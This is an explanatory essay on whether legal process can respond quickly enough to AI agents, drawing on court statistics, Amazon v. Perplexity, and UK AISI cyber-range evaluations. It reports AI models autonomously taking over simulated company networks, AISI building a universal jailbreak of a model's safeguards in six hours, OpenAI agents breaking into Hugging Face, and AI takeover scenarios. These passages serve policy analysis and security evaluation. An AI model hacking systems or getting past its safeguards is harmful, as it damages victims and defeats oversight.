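# Can Legal Process Keep Up with AI Agents That Act at Machine Speed?

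## What is the speed gap, and why might it matter?

The speed gap is the difference between how long an automated system takes to do harm and how long a legal system takes to stop it. A well-documented case occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices began to collapse at 2:32 in the afternoon. Within 15 minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 1,000 points, almost a tenth of its value. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock. Regulators investigated for five months and traced the trigger to one fund's large sale of futures contracts. Trading programs had then passed these contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in fourteen seconds. The authorities took almost five years to arrest Navinder Singh Sarao, a dealer in London who later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he never meant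 to complete.

Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, compares the two timescales and is careful about what the episode proves. Sarao's software did what he told it to do, so the crash was not a case of a machine out of control. The market also recovered without help from any court. Sarao was living at a known location, and the United States eventually obtained his extradition, after which he helped prosecutors with other cases. But this legal process could not have stopped the fall while it was happening.

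### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps, in software or in the physical world, with little human direction. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. Lepore's *Is A.I. Above the Law?* (2026) describes agents as AI models fitted with software "harnesses" that let them use tools. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a note for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details before it can do anything useful. An agent can also do damage with that access.

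*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The definition includes copies that an agent makes of itself and groups of agents acting together. For legal purposes, the important feature is the lack of human approval. If a clerk must approve every payment, payments go out no faster than the clerk can read. Without the clerk, they go out at "machine speed", which here means the pace that computation and networks allow, and no person can review each step.

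Agents have no legal personality, so a court cannot fine one or send it to prison. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) nevertheless calls them de facto subjects of law, because they can do things that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did them. In practice, a court has to act on the developer, the company that runs the agent, or a bank or cloud provider whose services the agent uses.

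### What legal process does

Legal process compensates victims, deters wrongdoing, disables wrongdoers and settles what the rules are. Delay does not damage these functions equally.

Compensation still works fairly well when it is delayed. A victim who receives damages two years late is worse off than one who receives them today, but a court can add interest, and the award is still worth having if the defendant can pay and money can make up for the loss. Deterrence works before the act, through the penalty a person expects, so a slow trial may weaken the threat without removing it. But deterrence requires someone to threaten. In his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman observes that legal systems typically aim to deter identifiable persons, human or corporate, or to allocate losses to them. The prospect of a fine may well influence the company that runs an agent, but that doesn't settle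 whether it influences the agent.

A slow pace can even help courts settle the rules. Judges hear both sides, higher courts correct mistakes, and the eventual decision guides people who had no part in the dispute.

The speed gap most directly affects the law's ability to disable a wrongdoer, which is meant to stop harm that is still going on. Prison, an order to stop an activity, a seizure of equipment, and the withdrawal of a licence all serve this purpose. An order that comes after the harm is complete may prevent a repetition, but it is too late to stop the original harm.

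### The four parts of response time

Response time is the total time from a harmful act to its effective stop. It has four parts: detection, attribution, authorisation and execution.

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon a fraudster posing as a supplier persuades a company to pay an invoice into the wrong account. Detection might come on Monday, when the real supplier asks for its money. Attribution means working out who did it. The bank can trace the payment to an account within hours, but the account holder may be a student who lent the account out for a fee, and the thief may be in another country. Authorisation means obtaining the legal power to act. The company's lawyers prepare evidence and ask a judge for a freezing order, which forbids anyone to move the money. Execution means carrying out the order. The lawyers send it to the receiving bank, a member of staff there reads it, and the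 bank blocks the account. If the thief has already moved the money, the order freezes an empty account and the work begins again at the next bank.

Suppose detection takes three days, attribution two days, authorisation one day, and execution four hours. The total response time is six days and four hours. If the judge grants the order in one hour instead of a day, the total falls only to five days and five hours. A faster court shortens only the authorisation step, which is often not the longest.

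In the 2010 crash, too, everyone on the trading floor saw prices fall, but nobody saw Sarao's part in it for years. American prosecutors dated their criminal complaint 11 February 2015 and announced the charges on 21 April. Finding him and building the case took most of the four years and nine months between the crash and the complaint, while obtaining the legal power to arrest him and using it seem to have taken only weeks.

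The steps in a response can sometimes be shortened or taken in a different order. A bank that already has authority to hold suspicious payments doesn't need a court order for each one, so authorisation takes almost no time. A victim may also be able to get an account frozen before learning who controls it.

AI agents put particular strain on attribution, which now requires identifying both the system and the person or company behind it. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They call this the legal attribution gap, and they have an interest in emphasizing it because they are promoting a register that ties each agent to a legal person. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, also supports the concern, pointing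 out that harm from agents rarely comes from a single defect. It may come from poor data, excessive permissions and vague instructions together. When several agents share a task, one may treat another's error as fact and act on it irreversibly before anyone has reviewed the steps.

Artzt and deVadoss also argue that human oversight within an organisation is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an act before the harm occurs. This test applies to courts and regulators with little change. Detection and attribution provide the information, authorisation provides the authority, and the time requirement applies to all four parts together.

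### Three speed problems

People who say that the law cannot keep up with AI may mean any of three things.

They may mean that legislation lags behind technology. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a proposal for the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, more than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright says the bill would expose those who build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

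The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson does not regard this lag as a fault. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that legislators should mostly resist writing laws for new technology. On his account, societies marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and the resulting rules protect established firms and age badly. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed knowledge they would need to write good rules, and that procedural burdens make agencies reluctant to revise existing ones. He prefers that judges apply general principles that predate the technology, such as liability for harm and punishment for fraud, case by case. This is a serious reply to the complaint that legislation lags behind technology. In Britain, for instance, the Computer Misuse Act made breaking into computers a crime in 1990, so that did not require a statute about AI agents.

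But Dickinson's solution relies on the courts, which take time to settle new questions. Is a company founder liable when her agent breaks the law in a way she did not foresee? What happens if two firms' agents fix prices without being told to? Should a company that deploys an agent pay for any harm the agent does, even if the company is not at fault? Blycha and colleagues complain that legal systems answer such questions slowly and in retrospect, if at all. Until they do, companies cannot be sure what precautions the law requires, insurers struggle to price the risk, and victims do not know whom to sue.

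Enforcement may still be slower than a single harmful campaign, even where the statute is old and clear and every court agrees on what it means. If an agent copies a company's files in an afternoon, the copying may be plainly illegal, but that does not make the response any faster. The number of cases may also be a problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that agents could carry out malicious activities at superhuman speed and scale even if they are no better than people at any one of them, and that regulators may find it hard to expand enforcement to match. An agency that can handle ten cases quickly and well may not cope with ten thousand.

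The speed gap discussed here is this slowness of enforcement. The other two lags matter when they delay the response to a particular act, for instance when a judge hesitates to issue an order because no earlier court has ruled on the point. A new statute helps only if it shortens one of the four parts, for example by requiring companies to report incidents sooner or by giving an official the power to act without waiting for a trial.

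### Chesterman on the problem of speed

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, wrote about speed as a legal problem before the current generation of AI agents. His 2020 paper starts with privacy. Divorce records were in theory public for decades, but employers or neighbours were unlikely to find them while the only copy was on paper in a government office. Computers removed that protection without any change in the rules. Chesterman sees a similar pattern in other fields, where fast machines let people do lawful things, such as trading shares or comparing prices, at a pace that existing regulation was not designed for. He says he is concerned with processing power and connectivity, not the pace of innovation, so his argument differs from the usual complaint that legislators are slow.

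He then distinguishes three ways in which speed can defeat regulation. Some harm becomes uncontainable. Information crosses borders almost instantly, so a ban in one country leaves copies in others and may advertise them. Britain's ban on former intelligence officer Peter Wright's memoir in the 1980s, for example, almost certainly raised its worldwide sales. Other harm becomes unstoppable. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and can do their damage before a person intervenes.

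Harm may also become undetectable. Suppose two shops use software that instantly matches any price cut by the other. Neither gains customers by cutting prices, so the programs may end up raising them in parallel. Customers pay more, as they would under an illegal price-fixing agreement, but there is no agreement for a prosecutor to find. American prosecutors brought a case in 2015 against people who had used an algorithm to fix poster prices on Amazon, but Chesterman notes that this was one of the simpler kinds of case because human conspirators had set up the program for that purpose.

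These distinctions match the four parts of response time quite closely. If nobody can detect a harm, the response never begins. If copies are out of reach abroad, a response may be authorised but still fail at execution. Speed is the only problem when a harm is visible and within reach but happens too quickly, and only then would a faster court help much.

Chesterman also doubts that slowing the machines down is the answer. Regulators can require data to stay within a country, or build delays into trading systems. He concedes that such measures may be the only way to keep using legal tools that work at a human pace, but he thinks they risk destroying what makes the systems valuable and does not expect them to last. He calls instead for new rules and institutions, with some role for AI systems in investigating breaches and upholding the law. In *Speed*, a chapter of *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman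 (2021) keeps to this position, arguing that automatic halts in trading will not address every problem that speed creates and that many of the questions are practical rather than conceptual.

That last judgement matters because, if the difficulty is practical, people can measure both sides of the gap and look for ways to narrow it without first deciding what an AI system is in law. However, Chesterman's examples come from an earlier period, and mostly concern lawful activity that became harmful when computers sped it up, or human offenders with fast tools. An agent that breaks into a system on its own is autonomous as well as fast, and he expected that combination to stretch or exceed regulators' tools.

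Some people expect law to restrain AI systems much as it restrains people and companies. If law is to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, it has to act before entrenchment, the point at which nobody can remove an actor from its position without unacceptable losses.

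## How long do lawsuits, regulators and prosecutors take?

Half of the federal civil lawsuits that ended in the United States in the year to 30 June 2026 had lasted less than seven months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Most lawsuits end without a trial because the parties settle, the plaintiff gives up or a judge dismisses the claim. In the year to September 2025, only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that ended did so at trial, or about one in 240, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. A claimant whose opponent keeps fighting until trial should expect to wait almost three years.

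The table below gives the main national medians. The figures for guilty pleas and jury trials come from U.S. Courts' *Table D-6*, which covers a slightly earlier year.

| Type of federal case | Year ending | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, from filing to any ending | June 2026 | 6.9 months |
| Civil, from filing to trial | June 2026 | 33.7 months |
| Felony, from charge to any ending | June 2026 | 7.4 months |
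| Criminal, ending in a guilty plea | September 2025 | 6.5 months |
| Criminal, ending in a jury trial | September 2025 | 23.4 months |

The first figure, the civil median, is unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because courts cleared out many old cases that year, each of which counted at its full age when it closed. Federal courts closed about 50% more cases that year than the year before, and the number of pending civil cases more than three years old fell from 261,163 to 124,112. The wait for a civil trial is a better guide to how long a contested claim takes, and it has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022. That wait varies widely by place, with a median of 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, and 66.4 months in the District of Columbia.

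In England and Wales, the average wait from claim to trial in early 2025 was about 50 weeks for small claims and about 75 weeks for larger ones, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. These figures are only a rough comparison because they are averages rather than medians, and many of the disputes are simpler than a federal lawsuit. They don't show that English courts would handle a dispute over an AI agent faster.

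### Prosecutors

The criminal medians leave out the investigation. They measure the time from when prosecutors file formal charges to acquittal or sentence, according to a note to U.S. Courts' *Table D-6A*. They would not include the years that American investigators spent finding Navinder Singh Sarao after the 2010 crash.

The mix of cases also lowers the medians. More than nine in ten defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025 pleaded guilty. Immigration offences made up nearly half of the defendants charged in the year to June 2026, while fraud made up about 7 percent. The typical case therefore has little in common with a contested prosecution over a new kind of computer crime.

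In one such prosecution, federal prosecutors in Manhattan alleged that the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in cryptocurrency from the operators of automated trading programs in about twelve seconds in April 2023. These bots watched for large pending purchases on the Ethereum network, bought the same coin just before each one and sold it just afterwards at a higher price. Prosecutors said that the brothers offered the bots some purchases as bait, then exploited a flaw in the software that passes along new blocks of transactions, which let them see the bots' orders early and rearrange the block. The bots' purchases went through, but the brothers sold before the bots could, leaving the bots with coins worth almost nothing.

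The brothers had prepared for months, but the taking itself lasted twelve seconds, which left no time for anyone to intervene. Prosecutors announced an indictment about 13 months later, in May 2024. The trial began in October 2025 and ended in a mistrial in November, when the jury failed to agree. That was 31 months after the taking and about 18 months after the indictment. For comparison, the median felony case in the same district took 14.3 months in the year to June 2026.

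The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted predatory traders within the rules of the network. The twelve jurors could not decide whether the unfamiliar technical manoeuvre was fraud, which suggests that finding the people responsible was only part of the delay. A mistrial leaves prosecutors free to try a defendant again, and a retrial adds more time.

### Regulators

Some prominent cases indicate the range of times regulators take, though regulators do not publish a single figure like the court medians. The European Commission opened formal proceedings in November 2010 over Google's treatment of rival shopping services. It fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017, six years and seven months later. Google appealed twice, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, almost 14 years after the proceedings opened.

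The European Union has since tried to write faster procedures into law. Its Digital Markets Act sets conduct rules for the largest online platforms in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove that each practice harms competition. Under the Act, the Commission must also aim to reach a decision within twelve months of opening a case. It issued the first fines under the Act, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025, about 13 months after opening its investigations. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and transparency on online services, took nearly two years, from the opening of the case against the social network X in December 2023 to the decision in December 2025.

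Clear rules and a deadline therefore seem to speed up investigations, although three cases of differing difficulty are too few to prove it. The fastest still took more than a year.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how long authorisation can take when the other parts of response time are not the obstacle. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon knew about the agent and which company was behind it. Amazon said in its lawsuit that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop, as reported in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

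Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar state law. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which binds a party while the case is being decided, 125 days later, on 9 March 2026. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), she found that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm without it because Perplexity had made clear that it would carry on.

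The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the day before. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the pause would last while the court considered the appeal. Perplexity filed its opening brief on 1 April, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) noted. Amazon answered on 22 April and the judges heard argument on 11 June, according to the case history in Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

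On 4 August, nine months after Amazon filed suit, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either computer-access law, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr. Mondaq reports that the reasoning depended on how Comet works. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and it limited its decision to the evidence before it.

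On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the appeal, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected the company's latest attempt. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

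At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, Law360). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant's use on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Almost 13 months after the suit began, the two companies were still arguing over which claims could go forward.

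The delay also protected Perplexity from what turned out to be a mistake. If the March injunction had taken effect on time, it would have kept a product off Amazon for 140 days on a legal theory that the appeals court then rejected. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had criticised the order as soon as it came out. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, he complained that Judge Chesney had not asked whether software acting on a customer's instructions differs from software that collects data for its maker. He thought an earlier case, in which the company Power Ventures had gathered Facebook users' information for a rival service, was an imperfect comparison.

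But the delay would have been the same if Amazon had been right. The agent would have kept shopping throughout, and only the August result would have been different. A court cannot know at the start whether a claim is right, so the time it allows for correcting mistakes also delays cases in which it makes none.

Amazon had a quicker option against another company's agent. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its shop. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from the service and Meta had declined, as Constantin reports. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon didn't need a judge's approval because it controls its own website. Such a block works only while the agent still needs to use the site and its makers haven't found a way around the block. Blocking doesn't help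 a company whose files have already left its servers.

### Why the process takes so long

Much of the time in a lawsuit is spent on steps meant to prevent mistakes. The plaintiff must give the defendant notice. In American federal cases, defendants then normally have 21 days to answer, or 60 if they waive formal delivery of the papers. Both sides gather evidence and demand documents from each other. A judge hears them, and the loser may appeal. Courts can shorten or postpone some of these steps with emergency orders, but a final judgment usually requires all of them.

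Disputes over jurisdiction can delay a case before the court considers the merits. The court must decide whether it has power over a defendant, who may be based in another state or country, and whether a different court should hear the case. Backlogs also slow cases. Federal trial courts had 847 pending cases per judgeship in June 2026, and more than a quarter of their civil cases were over three years old. The total number of pending cases had grown by almost 60,000 in a year.

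The parties may also want delay. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how lawyers use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to wear down their opponents. One side can demand far more documents than it needs, and the other can hide the useful ones among thousands of irrelevant pages. The side that finds the process more expensive has a reason to settle on worse terms. These tactics would suit a well-funded technology company defending a product that earns more each month.

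### Delay and reliance

Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that delay can also change who wins. His main example is the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, partly over whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted articles without permission. By May 2026 the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries. The parties had fought over which claims could proceed, whether to combine the case with others, and access to millions of users' conversations with chatbots. Wilf-Townsend saw no sign that the trial court was close to a decision, and he expects an appeal after that.

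He compares the case's docket with the growth of the industry. In the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, a letter about arrangements to question an expert. Over the first three months of that year, the annualised revenue of Anthropic, another AI company, rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

Wilf-Townsend argues that businesses come to rely on a practice while its legality is undecided. They invest in it, build products on it and sell those products to other companies, which then rely on it too. Eventually a ruling against the practice would harm many people who had no part in the original dispute. Judges could reasonably decide most of the important legal questions about AI either way, and Wilf-Townsend thinks few will choose the answer that threatens an industry whose planned investment for one year exceeds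 the output of most national economies. A claim that might have succeeded in 2023 could therefore fail in 2028, even if the law and the facts of the original act are the same.

His evidence for this last step is weaker than his evidence of delay. He points to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge William Alsup had exposed the company to liability over pirated copies of books without finding that training itself broke the law. That ruling is consistent with the theory, but Alsup may simply have thought that training was lawful. We would need to know how he would have ruled before the investment arrived to tell which explanation is right.

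*Amazon v. Perplexity* also complicates the argument. According to MediaPost, the Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." Shopping agents had hardly begun to attract the reliance that Wilf-Townsend describes, and their newness counted in their favour. The court based its decision mainly on the wording of the statute, so this remark is only limited evidence. But claimants who sue early may be told that a technology is too new to restrict, and those who sue later that too much depends on it.

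Wilf-Townsend argues that delay tends to entrench the existing state of affairs, which does not always favour AI companies. A hospital unsure of its liability may decide not to use an AI tool until courts settle the rules. Anthropic needed a quick preliminary injunction when it challenged the Department of Defense's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and would have suffered if that claim had moved as slowly as the copyright cases. Wilf-Townsend recommends clearer rules from agencies, independent auditors and faster court procedures, and says judges should sometimes accept a less complete record to reach an earlier answer.

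By this argument, legal process may be too slow for AI agents even when no single act is fast. An agent that businesses have used for three years is harder for a court to ban than one that appeared last week, regardless of what either has done.

### Could AI speed up the courts?

If AI has made harmful acts faster, it might also speed up the legal response. Lawyers already use it to sort documents, build timelines and write first drafts. In *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026), one litigator says that AI can find conflicts among a thousand documents early in a case, which might take a junior lawyer several weeks. That could shorten evidence gathering and help establish who is responsible for an act.

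Most of the lawyers Karp interviewed nevertheless said that their cases were not ending sooner. They spend some of the saved time checking the software's work for invented facts, and they must still choose their arguments, question witnesses and wait for the court. "Cases continue to move on the schedule the court sets," said Adam Shartzer of the firm Fish & Richardson. Interviews with a few litigators are limited evidence, and lawyers have reasons to stress the value of their own judgment, but they deal with court schedules every day.

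AI may also add to the queue. Karp cites a paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who found that people without lawyers brought 16.8 percent of federal cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from an earlier average of 11 percent. Docket entries in the first 180 days of such cases were 158 percent above the average from before AI tools became common. The rise coincided with the spread of those tools, but that does not prove they caused all of it. Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects a much larger increase because millions of people have legal complaints they cannot afford to pursue. Curl and colleagues report his rough estimate that litigation will grow two- to fivefold.

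Many of those complaints will be justified, and AI would be an improvement for the people who bring them. But Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, warns that overloaded judges tend to protect their time by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats". They may demand stronger evidence at the outset or treat more injuries as too small to matter. People would then get into court more easily but have narrower rights. He would rather see courts use AI themselves, both to manage cases and to help judges in their chambers.

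Hiring more judges would also help, but it would be expensive. Arbel calculates that moving all the money now spent on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. He thinks the courts may need to double their capacity.

Curl and colleagues accept that AI could make judges more efficient, and they mention an early report that it is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases more quickly. But they still regard the speed of human decision-makers as an upper limit, because even if software produced every brief instantly and for free, a judge would need time to read them and decide. Letting software decide cases would remove that limit, and they would allow this in arbitration if both sides freely agreed. They oppose it for the courts, partly because the American constitution probably requires human judges and partly because AI systems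 make things up. They acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement, not an empirical finding. The limit is therefore partly a social choice, and a society could choose differently for some kinds of decision.

The Perplexity appeal gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The court ruled 125 days after Perplexity filed its opening brief, and Amazon took 21 of those days to write its answer. If AI had let Amazon answer on the same day and nothing else had changed, the ruling would still have taken 104 days, including any further written argument, the wait for a hearing and the judges' deliberation. The judges took 54 days to rule after hearing both sides.

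## How fast can AI agents break in, move money and gain resources?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Amazon waited 125 days for its injunction against Perplexity, almost 200 times as long. But nobody was defending the simulated network. How much the model's speed matters also depends on what it would have gained by the time it finished.

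A single step, such as finding one flaw in a program or sending one payment, can take seconds or minutes. A campaign links many steps towards a goal, such as control of a network, and takes hours or days. Lasting gains, such as money that nobody can freeze or computers that the agent can keep using, seem to take weeks or longer, though there is little evidence. A court order that arrives after a week is too late to stop a single step and probably too late to stop a campaign, but it might still prevent a lasting gain.

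### Single steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task in 2026. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without seeing its original code. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, Digital Today reports, while AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on the task. The model was therefore about 70 times faster. This is one result on one task, and other tasks would give very different ratios. AI models still struggle with some things that people do quickly, as AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

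That article is mainly about time horizons, which are easy to mistake for speeds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or in five hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks, at 80 percent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. An agent with a longer horizon can carry on a chain of work for longer without help, which it must do to complete a campaign.

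### Whole campaigns

AISI tests campaigns on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table below gives completion rates from AISI's reports and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart.

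| Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Best result reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 matters despite its low score because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no company can withdraw it.

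These scores measure how reliably the agents finished, not how quickly. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long a person would take, so this evidence doesn't show that an agent "hacked a company in 20 hours". The range was also easy in some respects, because it had no active defenders, its designers had planted a route through it, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. It spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve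 hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

Zero Energy also reports a measured median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. If both models started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and worked at these speeds, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning and GPT-6 Astra shortly after noon on Sunday. A company that first checked its security alerts on Monday would be too late in both cases.

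But a company with people on duty all weekend might not be. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though still no login details. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks today.

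A separate evaluation gives some reason to think that defenders would make a difference. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on multi-stage attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evasion, or avoiding detection, hardly changed, rising from 51 percent to 52, so defenders may still have a chance to interrupt an attack. The model also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

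In other ways, the Zero Energy test may understate what AI agents can do. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI regards the scores as a minimum because better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them.

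AISI had disabled the safeguards that make public versions of these models refuse to help with attacks. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its researchers needed six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the system, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Attackers could also get around safeguards by using open-weight models. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, since they trail the leading models by about four to six months.

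The range results therefore show only that some agents can complete an unopposed attack on a small network in less than a day, for less than a lawyer charges for an hour. The tests did not measure how long agents would take against a competent security team. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents do outside a simulation, because it took place on a real company's systems.

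### Moving stolen money

The best measurements of how fast stolen money moves come from thefts by humans. On 4 February 2025, hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied wallet software to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. They needed 17 days to reach the money, but then a single approved transaction gave them control of the wallet. On 21 February they took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later.

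TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the thieves had moved at least $160 million through illicit channels within 48 hours. On 4 March, 11 days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou said the thieves had converted 83 percent of the stolen ether into bitcoin and spread it across almost 7,000 wallets. By his count, investigators could still trace 77 percent of the money, could no longer trace 20 percent, and had frozen only 3 percent.

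Tracing the money wasn't enough to recover it. Anyone can see a bitcoin wallet's balance, but moving the money requires the wallet's secret key, so the police must usually wait until the thief sends it to a business that obeys court orders. The thief has trouble spending the money because the police could seize it there. In December 2025 Chainalysis, another tracing company, reported that North Korean groups typically take about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a large theft, though they may move the money out of the victim's reach within seconds.

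Global Ledger, a Swiss tracing company, studied 119 cryptocurrency thefts from the first half of 2025. In the fastest case, the money began to move four seconds after the theft. In another, the thieves finished laundering the money in under three minutes. In about 68 percent of the thefts, the money was moving before anyone publicly reported the loss, and in about 23 percent the laundering was complete by then. Public reports came an average of 37 hours after the theft.

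Four seconds is too short for a person to type in a transfer, so the thieves in the fastest cases must have prepared software in advance. An AI agent therefore probably couldn't speed up the initial transfer much. It might make more difference in the following weeks, when thieves have to choose routes, open accounts and react to freezes, but these studies do not test that. Companies like Global Ledger sell tracing services, so they have an interest in stressing how quickly money disappears. The 37 hours probably overstates how long detection takes, because a victim may notice the theft well before it is publicly reported.

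### Flaws in smart contracts

Breaking in and taking the money can be a single act when the target is a smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under its own rules, without a person approving the payment. Anyone who finds the right kind of flaw in the program can make it pay them.

*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The researchers recreated each contract on a private copy of the blockchain and gave the agent an hour to find a flaw and write a working attack. Together, the models succeeded on 207 contracts, in simulated thefts worth $550 million at the prices of the time.

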